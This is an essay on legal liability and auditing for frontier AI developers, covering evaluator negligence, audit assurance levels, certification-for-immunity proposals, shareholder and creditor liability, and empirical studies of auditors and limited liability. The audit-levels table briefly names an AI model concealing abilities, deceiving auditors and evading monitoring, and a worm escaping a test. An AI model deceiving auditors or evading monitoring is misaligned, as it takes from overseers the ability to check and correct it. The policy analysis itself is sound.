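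Suppose an AI evaluator carelessly reports that a model cannot help anyone attack hospital computers, and a criminal uses the model to do so. An investor who bought the developer's shares after reading a public summary of the report would probably have no negligence claim against the evaluator. A bank might have one under section 552 if the evaluator knew the developer would use the report to get a loan from that bank. A patient injured when the attack shut down medical equipment could try a claim under section 324A. So could a business whose machines were physically damaged, though it is less clear that wiped data would count as physical harm.

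The patient's claim would still be difficult. An evaluator that overlooks a danger has not necessarily increased it, so the patient would probably have to show reliance, for example that the developer released the model or cut its own testing because of the report. The court would also look at what the evaluator had agreed to do. An evaluator that agreed to spend three weeks testing a model's hacking skills did not promise to check whether the model can help make a biological weapon. An evaluator that agrees to a fuller investigation may therefore expose itself to more claims.

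Evaluators can limit some of this liability by contract. A clause can cap the developer's claims at the fee. A warning that nobody else should rely on the report makes it harder for a bank to claim that its reliance was justified. Neither binds the injured patient, although both may help the evaluator argue that it never undertook to protect her.

The developer could also indemnify the evaluator against the patient's claim. This protects a small evaluator from ruin but removes its financial reason to check more carefully, as long as the developer can pay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long taken the position that an auditor is not independent if the client indemnifies it against the auditor's own negligence. In the invented catastrophe, the developer could not honour the indemnity.

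### Independence and the depth of an audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the developers they audit and not to depend on any one developer for much of their revenue. Other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client as the danger point, but this may be too strict for AI, which has few frontier developers. The auditor's pay should not depend on its findings. Even then, the auditor may soften its conclusions to keep the client or its access to future models.

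One solution is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, such as an insurer, a fund run by a regulator or the industry through a levy. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards a new payment model by the end of 2026, but they do not choose between these options because evidence is scarce, though a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has tested one alternative.

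They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
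| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable later that year. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. The hypothetical $5 million check would therefore cost about as much as audits that nobody yet knew how to do.

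An audit's assurance level also matters in court. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show that they took reasonable care, and a favourable audit might help a developer shift the blame to the user. Under a negligence rule, a clean report could therefore leave victims to bear the losses. That would be hard to justify with an AAL-1 audit, in which the auditor takes much of what the company says at face value. An audit can also hurt a developer, since a warning it ignored would be good evidence of carelessness.

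Auditors worry that a developer might sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and that a small auditor could face claims far larger than its fee. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrow safe harbour for auditors whose good-faith work follows best practice. They also warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover.

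### Certification in return for immunity

The best-known plan to link verification with liability would protect the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private certifiers, each with its own safety standards. Developers that chose to be certified would have a yearly audit and could not be sued in tort for harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813 took up a similar idea.

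The immunity would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Other laws, such as consumer protection, would still apply. If the developer's researchers let a worm escape from a test, the dentist could still sue the developer. If a customer used the model to write the same worm, the dentist would have to pursue the customer, whom she might never identify, or prove that the developer had been grossly negligent.

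Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network, whose providers do not pay for crimes that customers commit with them. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, and that one bad court ruling could set the American industry back by months. He also cites estimates that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims. But unlike telephone companies, AI developers normally train their systems to refuse criminal requests. Ball himself lists making models resist jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. Under his plan, ordinary negligence claims over misuse could no longer force developers to do this work, so the certifier's standards would have to require it.

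The hypothetical example shows how much depends on the certifier. Suppose the $400 billion accident would result from a customer's misuse, and the developer would be strictly liable without immunity.

| Arrangement | Chance of the accident in a year | Developer's expected payments | Expected loss left with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, superficial check | 2% | $1 billion | $7 billion |
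| Liability, thorough check | 1% | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Immunity, thorough check | 1% | $0 | $4 billion |
| Immunity, superficial check | 2% | $0 | $8 billion |

Immunity is worth up to $1 billion a year to the developer and its investors. The best argument for the scheme is that a certifier could use this to demand precautions that the developer would not take under liability alone, even some costing nearly $1 billion. If immunity led to a thorough check that would not otherwise happen, the public's expected loss would fall from $7 billion to $4 billion, although victims of the remaining accidents would get nothing from the developer.

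However, immunity also removes the developer's $500 million interest in having the check done well. Unless a superficial check amounts to gross negligence, the cheapest certificate gives the developer the same protection as the best one, so certifiers competing for its business have a reason to lower their standards.

Ball anticipates this race to the bottom. In his proposal, if a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose immunity. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. He calls it a blunt instrument, so the commission may be reluctant to use it. If one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would remove immunity from companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball does not say whether victims of the original accident could then sue.

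A certifier that loses its licence loses only what the licence is worth. If it also had to pay victims out of its $100 million in assets, the thorough check would pay for itself only if the licence were worth at least another $400 million in future profits and revocation after an accident were certain. Ball wants certifiers to compete, partly to keep compliance costs down, but competition would also reduce those profits.

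*Liability for Misuse of Models*, an online critique of the proposal, argues that people care less about losing future revenue than about losing money they have already put up. It proposes that certifiers post a bond, which could also help compensate victims. In the example, a $500 million bond would be enough to make the certifier do the check if it lost the whole bond after an accident. The critique also reports that Ball cited London's Alternative Investment Market as an existing example of competing private overseers. Companies listed there must hire a "nominated adviser", which confirms that they meet the admission rules and reports breaches to the exchange.

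Ball offers an optional ceiling on the immunity, which could end for incidents that cause more than, for example, $500 million of property damage. This would restore the developer's incentive to prevent the hypothetical catastrophe, because all of its $50 billion would be at risk again. He also suggests a weaker version in which courts would presume, above the ceiling, that the developer had been careful unless the victims proved otherwise. *Liability for Misuse of Models* would make a ceiling compulsory, set it at roughly $50 million to $70 million and require developers to carry insurance. Below any ceiling, victims of misuse would still bear losses they could not recover from the customer.

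Ball and Weil, who disagree about tort liability, both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues are cautious about immunity from liability. They think the case for it is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They say that broad immunity in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

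## Models of the investor's share: limited liability, disclosure and compensation

In the invented example, investors who knew that a developer was careless would pay less for its shares, but the drop would be too small to give its managers a financial reason to buy the oversight.

### What disclosure does to the share price

Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has no debts, so its $50 billion belongs entirely to its shareholders. We look at a single year, ignore profits and assume share buyers care only about the average outcome. A developer that skips the extra oversight has a 2% chance of losing everything, so its shares are worth 50 − 2% × 50 = $49 billion. If it buys the oversight, it spends $1 billion and has a 1% chance of losing everything, so its shares are worth 50 − 1 − 1% × 50 = $48.5 billion. The developer is worth more if it skips the oversight, even when every share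 buyer knows this, because limited liability leaves $350 billion of the harm out of the share price.

Now suppose the careless company hides the risk and buyers believe the chance of an accident is 1%. They value the company at $49.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion too much. Someone who buys 1% of the shares pays $495 million for a stake worth $490 million.

If shareholders had to pay for all $400 billion of harm, the careless company would be worth $42 billion and the careful one $45 billion. Managers who wanted a higher share price would then buy the oversight, provided investors could tell the two companies apart.

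| Shareholders' liability and buyers' information | Careless company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, buyers know the risk | $49 billion | $48.5 billion |
| Limited, buyers assume 1% for both | $49.5 billion | $48.5 billion |
| For all the harm, buyers know the risk | $42 billion | $45 billion |
| For all the harm, buyers assume 1% for both | $46 billion | $45 billion |

Disclosure eliminates the overpayment and halves the reward for carelessness, from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, but the public's expected uncompensated loss stays at $7 billion a year. That loss will fall only if someone acts on the information. Customers or regulators might, but shareholders have no financial reason to.

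Liability for the whole harm does not work without disclosure either. If buyers cannot see the risk, they overpay for the careless company by $4 billion, and it still sells for $1 billion more than the careful one. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) expected that investors with more at stake would demand far more information about risks, and that managers and analysts would supply it.

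But a company can disclose only what it has found. A developer that investigates and discovers a 2% risk loses $0.5 billion in market value when it tells investors, while one that never investigates can truthfully say it knows of no such risk. Ramakrishnan considers liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

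### Making shareholders answer for the harm

The usual defence of limited liability is that stock markets need it. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, recount Henry Manne's argument that wealthy people would avoid small investments if every share put all their personal assets at risk. They would hold shares in fewer companies and watch each one more closely.

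Hansmann and Kraakman reply that this is a good argument only against joint liability, under which a victim could pursue the richest shareholder for everything. They propose that shareholders pay whatever damages the company cannot, each in proportion to the shares they hold. If a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay, an investor with 5% of the shares could owe the full $200 million under joint liability, but only $10 million under their rule. The rule would cover tort victims, but lenders and suppliers would still have no claim on shareholders because they can negotiate their terms in advance.

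In the example, the owners of $50 billion of shares would owe another $350 billion, or $7 for every dollar invested. Someone with $1,000 of shares would lose the $1,000 and owe another $7,000.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to cost more than about five times a listed company's value. At five times, a small investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000, and an institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of its assets. In the AI example the harm is eight times the company's value, so the small investor would lose $40,000 and the institution 1.6% of its assets. Investors can survive such losses if they spread their money widely, and Hansmann and Kraakman expected small investors to move into mutual funds. But a disaster that disabled computers around the world would probably also reduce the value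 of investors' other shares at the time they had to pay.

Collecting from thousands of shareholders would be expensive. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of a failed company's customers, and that courts could add the collection costs to the bill of any shareholder who contested it and lost. They add that collection can serve its purpose without reaching everyone. In the example, it could. The developer needs $100 billion at risk before the oversight pays for itself, and it already has $50 billion, so investors would only have to expect courts to collect another $50 billion, a seventh of what shareholders would owe. A rule limiting each shareholder's bill to the value of their shares, like the double liability that American bank shareholders once faced, would raise just enough if everyone paid.

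Since shares change hands every day, the law would also have to say which shareholders owe the money. If it chose whoever held the shares when the court gave judgment, people with money would sell before then to people without any. If it chose whoever held them when the harm occurred, courts would have to put a date on injuries that develop over decades, as asbestos diseases do. Hansmann and Kraakman would fix liability at the earliest of three moments:

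- victims file their claims;
- managers become aware that such claims are highly probable;
- the company dissolves without a successor that takes on its liabilities.

For the escaped worm, this would probably be the day the developer's managers understood how far it had spread. Anyone who owned shares that day would remain liable after selling them. Later buyers would owe nothing for the worm, so trading could continue.

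Hansmann and Kraakman reject another objection, that small shareholders should not be liable because they do not control the company and so cannot make it safer. They imagine a company with $2 billion in assets that does $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excused shareholders from the last $1 billion, it would also excuse them from the first $2 billion, yet hardly anyone thinks that large companies should be free of tort liability. Even if managers ignored the share price, liability would lead investors to put less money into dangerous companies. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that investors would also be less willing to hold the large stakes that give them a reason to supervise managers.

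### Shareholders who cannot be made to pay

The proposal's hardest problem is that shares might end up with people whom courts cannot reach. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that these investors would specialise in owning dangerous companies, while others could use financial contracts to get much the same returns without holding the shares. If he is right, even the necessary seventh might be impossible to collect.

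Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, replied that courts could disregard investment funds that existed only to avoid liability, but they found foreign shareholders harder to deal with. They suggested, among other things, that in risky industries at least 60% of a company's shareholders should be people or institutions from whom American courts could collect, unless the company bought a large amount of insurance. They admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, objected that existing limits on the reach of state courts and state law would stop individual states from adopting such a rule, although a federal law might work. Neither critic persuaded Hansmann and Kraakman, but their plan for keeping collection costs down relied on federal legislation, which could bring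 all the claims from one disaster into a single court. They acknowledged that someone would still have to weigh the costs of their rule against its benefits.

A dangerous business could also pass to owners with little to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman describe "high rollers" who put most of what they have into such a business, borrow the rest and accept the risk of personal bankruptcy. They doubt that many people have the skill to run a chemical plant and enough money to buy one, but too little to pay for an accident. Frontier AI development is also expensive, which should limit the number of high rollers, but a small company that adapts someone else's published model needs much less capital.

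The proposal would make it harder for a large company to put its riskiest work in a small subsidiary, since the parent, as its shareholder, would have to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman expected their rule to be used mostly against parent companies and the owners of private firms. They still wanted it to cover listed companies, because a parent could otherwise escape liability by selling a few of the subsidiary's shares to the public.

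*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes making the people who control a company liable instead of all its shareholders. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit rather than thousands. Controllers anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts, and those who did not pay a judgment could no longer do business in the United States. For the hypothetical developer, a controller with another $50 billion would be enough to make the oversight break even. A very large parent company might have that much, but most founders would not. Victims would still go without most of the money they were owed.

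Verstein, another law professor, would make the state where a company is incorporated responsible for the costs of limited liability. He argues that states now compete for incorporation fees by offering generous protection, while victims elsewhere bear the cost. His plan would give states a reason to write better rules, but their taxpayers would fund any payments, so the public would still bear the loss.

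Scholars also disagree about how often limited liability leaves victims unpaid. LoPucki cites an estimate that the risks limited liability shifts to others cost the American economy 20% of its output. Schley calls unpaid victims a "phantom problem", because there are so few examples of corporations failing to compensate them. But Hansmann and Kraakman counted eleven major asbestos companies that had gone bankrupt between 1982 and 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, left $1.7 billion in a trust for victims, but the trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Counting bankruptcies also understates the problem, because victims may accept a low settlement when they know the company cannot pay more. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company worth $3 billion that does $10 billion of harm, settles for $2.5 billion and stays in business.

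### Lenders, suppliers and injured people

So far the developer has had no debts. Suppose it still has $50 billion in assets, but has borrowed $20 billion against its data centres and owes $10 billion to suppliers and unsecured lenders. Its shares are then worth about $20 billion. After the accident, lenders with collateral take their $20 billion first, and everyone else shares the remaining $30 billion in proportion to what they are owed. This is roughly how American bankruptcy law works.

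| Who comes first | Secured lenders receive | Suppliers and unsecured lenders receive | Injured people receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders, as now | $20 billion | $0.7 billion | $29.3 billion |
| Injured people | $0 | $0 | $50 billion |
| All lenders and suppliers | $20 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

One argument for paying injured people first is that they never agreed to take the risk. A bank can examine the developer and charge more interest or refuse to lend, but the dentist with the damaged computer had no chance to negotiate or refuse the risk.

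The order in which creditors are paid also affects how careful a developer is. Under the present rule, secured lenders are repaid in full even after a catastrophe, so they have no reason to charge a careless developer more. If injured people were paid first, lenders and suppliers would lose all $30 billion in an accident. To cover that risk, they would need an extra $0.6 billion a year from a careless developer but only $0.3 billion from a careful one. As Hansmann and Kraakman explain, borrowing would then no longer protect a company from the cost of accidents, and banks would have a reason to monitor safety on the victims' behalf.

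Paying injured people first has a modest effect in the example. Under the present ranking, the oversight saves shareholders, lenders and suppliers a total of about $0.3 billion a year. If injured people were paid first, the saving would be $0.5 billion, the same as when the developer had no debts, but still only half of what the oversight costs. Changing the ranking affects who gets the company's $50 billion but doesn't increase that amount.

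Hansmann and Kraakman think this reform might work better than shareholder liability for many private firms. For listed companies, they prefer that the company pay lenders and suppliers first and that injured people collect whatever they are still owed from shareholders. They argue that a company's many small creditors are poorly placed to judge the risk of an accident, while shareholders can spread it across their portfolios. Lenders willing to take the risk could agree to rank behind the victims in return for higher interest.

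Their preference makes sense only if shareholders actually pay. With limited liability, putting lenders and suppliers first would cut what injured people receive from $29.3 billion to $20 billion. With proportionate liability, the owners of $20 billion of shares would owe $380 billion, or $19 for every dollar invested. The more a company borrows, the fewer shares the liability is spread over, and the harder it becomes to collect.

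### Compensation for misled shareholders

Investors who bought shares while a company was hiding a risk can sue it for misleading them. In the United States they usually do so through a class action, in which a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. But the company pays the compensation, so the money ultimately comes from its own shareholders.

In the earlier example, the debt-free developer's shares were priced at $49.5 billion in total when they were worth $49 billion. If half of them changed hands before the truth came out, the buyers overpaid by $0.25 billion. When the company pays them that amount, they provide half of the money themselves, because they own half the company. The rest comes from shareholders who neither bought nor sold, and who deceived nobody. The sellers keep their $0.25 billion gain. If some of the buyers have since sold their shares, the current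 shareholders are paying former ones.

In securities class actions, current shareholders in effect pay former ones, which lawyers call the circularity problem. Coffee (2006) concludes in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* that these lawsuits impose enormous penalties but achieve little compensation and only limited deterrence. A large fund that trades constantly may be a buyer in one case, a seller in another and uninvolved in a third, so its gains and losses tend to cancel out over many cases, but it still pays its share of the legal fees. According to a critique published by the Cato Institute (2014), former shareholders received very little from current ones, while lawyers and expert witnesses took large sums.

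Compensating misled investors can also leave a developer with less money to pay members of the public injured in a later accident. American bankruptcy law ranks shareholders' fraud claims behind those of creditors, including the injured. This protects the injured if the shareholders have not been paid when the company goes bankrupt, but usually not if it settled with them long before.

In *Confronting the Circularity Problem in Private Securities Litigation*, Fisch (2009) defends compensating investors who research companies before they trade. Their trading makes share prices more accurate, and accurate prices pressure managers to make better decisions, which also benefits shareholders who never trade. If a company could deceive these investors without compensating them, they would presumably do less research. An investor who studies a developer's safety spending before buying its shares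 is doing this kind of research.

Fisch's reply is a good reason to protect that research, but more accurate prices do not necessarily make the public safer. In the example, a perfectly informed market still values the careless company at $0.5 billion more than the careful one. Managers under pressure from that market would skip the oversight. Lawsuits over misleading statements could therefore do what Fisch hopes for investors and still leave outsiders exposed to the full risk.

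### Making executives or verifiers pay instead

Coffee would keep these lawsuits but shift more of the penalties to the people responsible, by changing how cases settle, what insurance covers and how lawyers earn their fees. He thinks the present system benefits executives, insurers and the lawyers who bring the cases, but not investors.

Deterring an executive can take much less money than compensating everyone who overpaid for shares. Suppose the developer's chief executive owns 1% of the shares and gains $5 million by selling them while the risk is hidden. If the chance of being caught is one in two, a penalty of more than $10 million would make the deception lose money on average. But $10 million would cover only about 4% of what the buyers overpaid.

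At present, executives rarely pay even this much. The D&O Diary (2015), a blog about the liability of directors and officers, reports Judge Jed Rakoff's observation that settlements with individuals typically stay within the limits of the insurance their company bought for them. Shareholders therefore bear the cost of the insurance, and the company still pays the largest sums. Personal penalties deter executives only if the company cannot cover them.

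Personal liability would be harder to use against catastrophes. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that managers who were personally liable for all the harm their company could not pay for might spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign. Those who stayed might be people with few assets who accepted the risk for a very high salary, so they too would be judgment-proof.

According to Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?*, Coffee has also proposed shifting more liability from the company to gatekeepers such as accountants and investment banks. A verifier that certified oversight the developer had never carried out would then compensate investors with its own owners' money, so the investors would not be funding their own compensation. Higher fees would pass some of the cost back to the developer's shareholders, but a careful verifier could charge less than a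 careless one if investors and insurers could tell them apart.

The hypothetical verifier has only $100 million, less than half of the $250 million that buyers overpaid. If an accident followed, injured people might sue the verifier too. Lawmakers who made verifiers liable to investors would therefore have to decide whether the dentist or the shareholders should be paid first.

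## Experiments and statistical studies of liability and auditing

The models predict how companies and verifiers behave if they weigh the cost of care against their expected losses. Nobody can test this on catastrophes, because they are too rare and no government would assign liability at random. Researchers have instead studied factories, nineteenth-century banks, medical suppliers and volunteers in laboratories. None of this research concerns AI companies, so it is useful only to the extent that developers and verifiers face similar choices.

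### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court has required many heavily polluting plants to choose and pay an outside auditor for a yearly report. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and sends the report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480. At most plants, taking all the readings would have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently making readings up.

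With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
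- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the engineers rechecked a sample of them towards the end of the second year. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would presumably attract little attention.

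| System | Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

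Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants that released their water without further treatment averaged 191. But a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

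Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. Accurate reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

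The trial did not change anyone's liability. Auditors became more honest because of changes to who chose them, paid them and checked their work. Since the plants received these changes as a package, Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses.

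The parts of the reform may also depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If rechecks were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants could keep hiring the ones known for it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors.

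### Liability rules in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can change the liability rule itself, which the Gujarat trial did not. *Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that compared strict liability, negligence and no liability. In the experiment, a firm could invest in safety to make an accident less likely, but the authorities could not see how much it had invested. An accident harmed third parties, and the firm could not always afford to compensate them.

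In a 2012 experiment by Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more safety than no liability. But liability made much less difference than theory predicted, mainly because participants invested far more in safety than predicted when they were not liable. They may have done so because they disliked hurting strangers. Company managers may feel the same, but they also face pressure from investors and competitors that laboratory volunteers do not.

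Participants' investment did not depend on how much the firm could pay. The theory that Angelova and colleagues were testing predicted this for their experiment, although the result seems to contradict Shavell's judgment-proof problem. When a company chooses between fixed levels of care, extra wealth matters only if it takes the company past a threshold, such as the $100 billion in the invented example.

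*Laws and Norms* describes another experiment in which participants could benefit themselves by taking actions that might harm strangers. Some faced no law, while others faced strict liability or negligence, with strong or weak enforcement. Under weak enforcement, the expected penalty was too small to deter a purely selfish person. *Laws and Norms* concludes that liability rules made people behave more considerately, and that strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence. A rule may therefore influence behaviour partly because people learn from it what they owe one another. The accident model omits this effect, which could matter most where the developer has too little money for the financial incentive to work.

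Experimenters have also studied how courts should divide damages between an auditor and its client. Suppose investors overpaid $250 million for a developer's shares, the developer is bankrupt, and a court finds the verifier 20% responsible. Under proportionate liability, the verifier owes $50 million. Under joint liability, it owes the full $250 million, which would ruin a verifier with $100 million in assets. Dopuch, King and Schatzberg (1994) studied this kind of choice between liability rules in the laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation of Alternative Damage-Sharing Liability Regimes with an Auditing Perspective*.

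Auditors had strong reasons to care about the answer. *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, a paper about another auditing experiment, cites reports that the six largest accounting firms were spending more than 15% of their audit and accounting revenue on liability insurance. The profession lobbied hard for new rules on sharing damages.

How courts calculate damages can also matter. King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, combined strict liability and negligence with two measures of damages. One measure covered investors' actual losses, and the other did not depend on how much they had invested. Investors have less reason to avoid a risky company if the auditor must repay whatever they lose. A fixed amount avoids this problem but may not cover large investors' losses.

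In all these experiments, the experimenters decide how likely an accident is, how much harm it does and how much safety costs. This limitation is especially important for AI, because verifiers of AI models would have to estimate all three, and they might disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

Real companies have also faced sudden changes in liability. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average. If a subsidiary owned the site and could not pay, the government could sometimes collect from its parent company, but until 1998 this depended on where the site was. In some parts of the country, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled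 the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, parents were usually liable only if they had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. After that, a parent company that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had run the polluting site itself. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment, since it gave parents new protection in some regions while parents in others already had it. They compared plants in the two groups of regions, using data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003.

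Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries in the affected regions increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% over the next five years. The estimated increase was about 17% for plants whose parents were listed companies. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution is a less likely explanation. The affected subsidiaries did not increase production or employment, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production processes to prevent pollution.

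The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries that were least able to pay, as Shavell's model predicts. It was also driven by companies that paid their executives in ways that rewarded bigger swings in the share price, such as with stock options. Managers with options gain a lot from a good outcome and lose little from a disaster, much like the owners of a company with limited liability. Federal rules on handling waste at operating plants stayed in force, but they evidently did not replace all of the incentive that the ruling had removed.

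The 5% to 9% figure should be read with some caution, because it is not the percentage increase in pounds of waste. Akey and Appel added one to the pounds, took the logarithm, and compared the change in that logarithm with its average. About 85% of their observations recorded no ground waste, and Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw showed in *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (2022) that estimates based on such logarithms can even get the direction of an effect wrong. The decline in pollution prevention is more convincing, because Akey and Appel measured it by whether a plant had taken a preventive step. Plants with listed parents also became about three percentage points more likely to put a given chemical into the ground at all. Both results suggest that the increase was real, but its size is uncertain.

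Investors seem to have gained from the ruling. Around the time of the oral arguments, the shares of parent companies with many affected plants rose by about 1% relative to those of other parents. Their prices did not react to the judgment itself, perhaps because the judges' questions had already suggested how they would rule. In the invented example, a developer is worth $0.5 billion more if it skips the oversight. Akey and Appel's results suggest that shareholders in real markets similarly gained from a rule that led to more pollution.

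When a polluter cannot pay for a cleanup, the public may have to. Akey and Appel cite government cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim. These cases count against Schley's description of unpaid corporate victims as a "phantom problem".

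### Bankers with less to lose

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies a change in the liability of individual managers, rather than of companies as in the superfund ruling. In the nineteenth century, American states began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but the New England laws in the study applied only to couples who married after the laws passed. A banker who married after his state's law could therefore protect some of the family's wealth if his bank failed, while one who had married earlier could not.

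Koudijs and colleagues compared banks run by the two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that the results arose simply because bankers who married later were more reckless. But the study can't rule this out, because wedding dates were not randomly assigned.

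Limiting liability can be worthwhile if it encourages useful investment. Koudijs and colleagues looked for this benefit by examining whether about 1,000 manufacturing firms had adopted steam power, which required a large initial investment. Firms were more likely to use steam where local banks had more capital, but it made no difference whether the bankers had the new protection. Greater liability apparently made bankers more careful without depriving local factories of money for steam engines. However, the study covered only one kind of investment and provides little evidence about projects too risky for any cautious banker.

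The bankers' behaviour fits the idea that personal penalties can deter even when they don't cover everyone's losses. A banker whose family wealth was too small to repay every depositor could still be deterred by the prospect of losing it. The steam-power result does not support Hansmann and Kraakman's fear that personally liable managers would resign or become far too cautious. But these bankers faced losses on the scale of a local bank, and modern executives usually have insurance.

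### Suppliers of medical implants

Companies can respond to liability by leaving a business. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Silicone breast implants led to many more lawsuits around the same time. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants, although implant makers still wanted to buy them.

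Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that this increase in liability risk led to a large fall in new implant technology but had no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for polymers, the type of material involved. The harm to innovation thus appeared one step down the supply chain from the companies whose liability risk had grown. A large chemical company has many other uses for its polymers and loses little by giving up a small market, but an implant maker that cannot get the right material may have no product.

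Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. A company that only supplies materials or parts for an implant can usually get itself removed early from a lawsuit over it. It loses this protection if what it supplied did not meet the agreed specifications. Patients can still sue the company that designed and made the implant, but if that company is bankrupt, as Vitek was, they may find that nobody else has to pay.

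Lawsuits can also reduce the number of new products without stopping research. In a second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) combined data on lawsuits against leading medical-device companies with data on those companies' product launches. After a lawsuit, the sued company and others selling the same kind of device launched fewer new products. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting.

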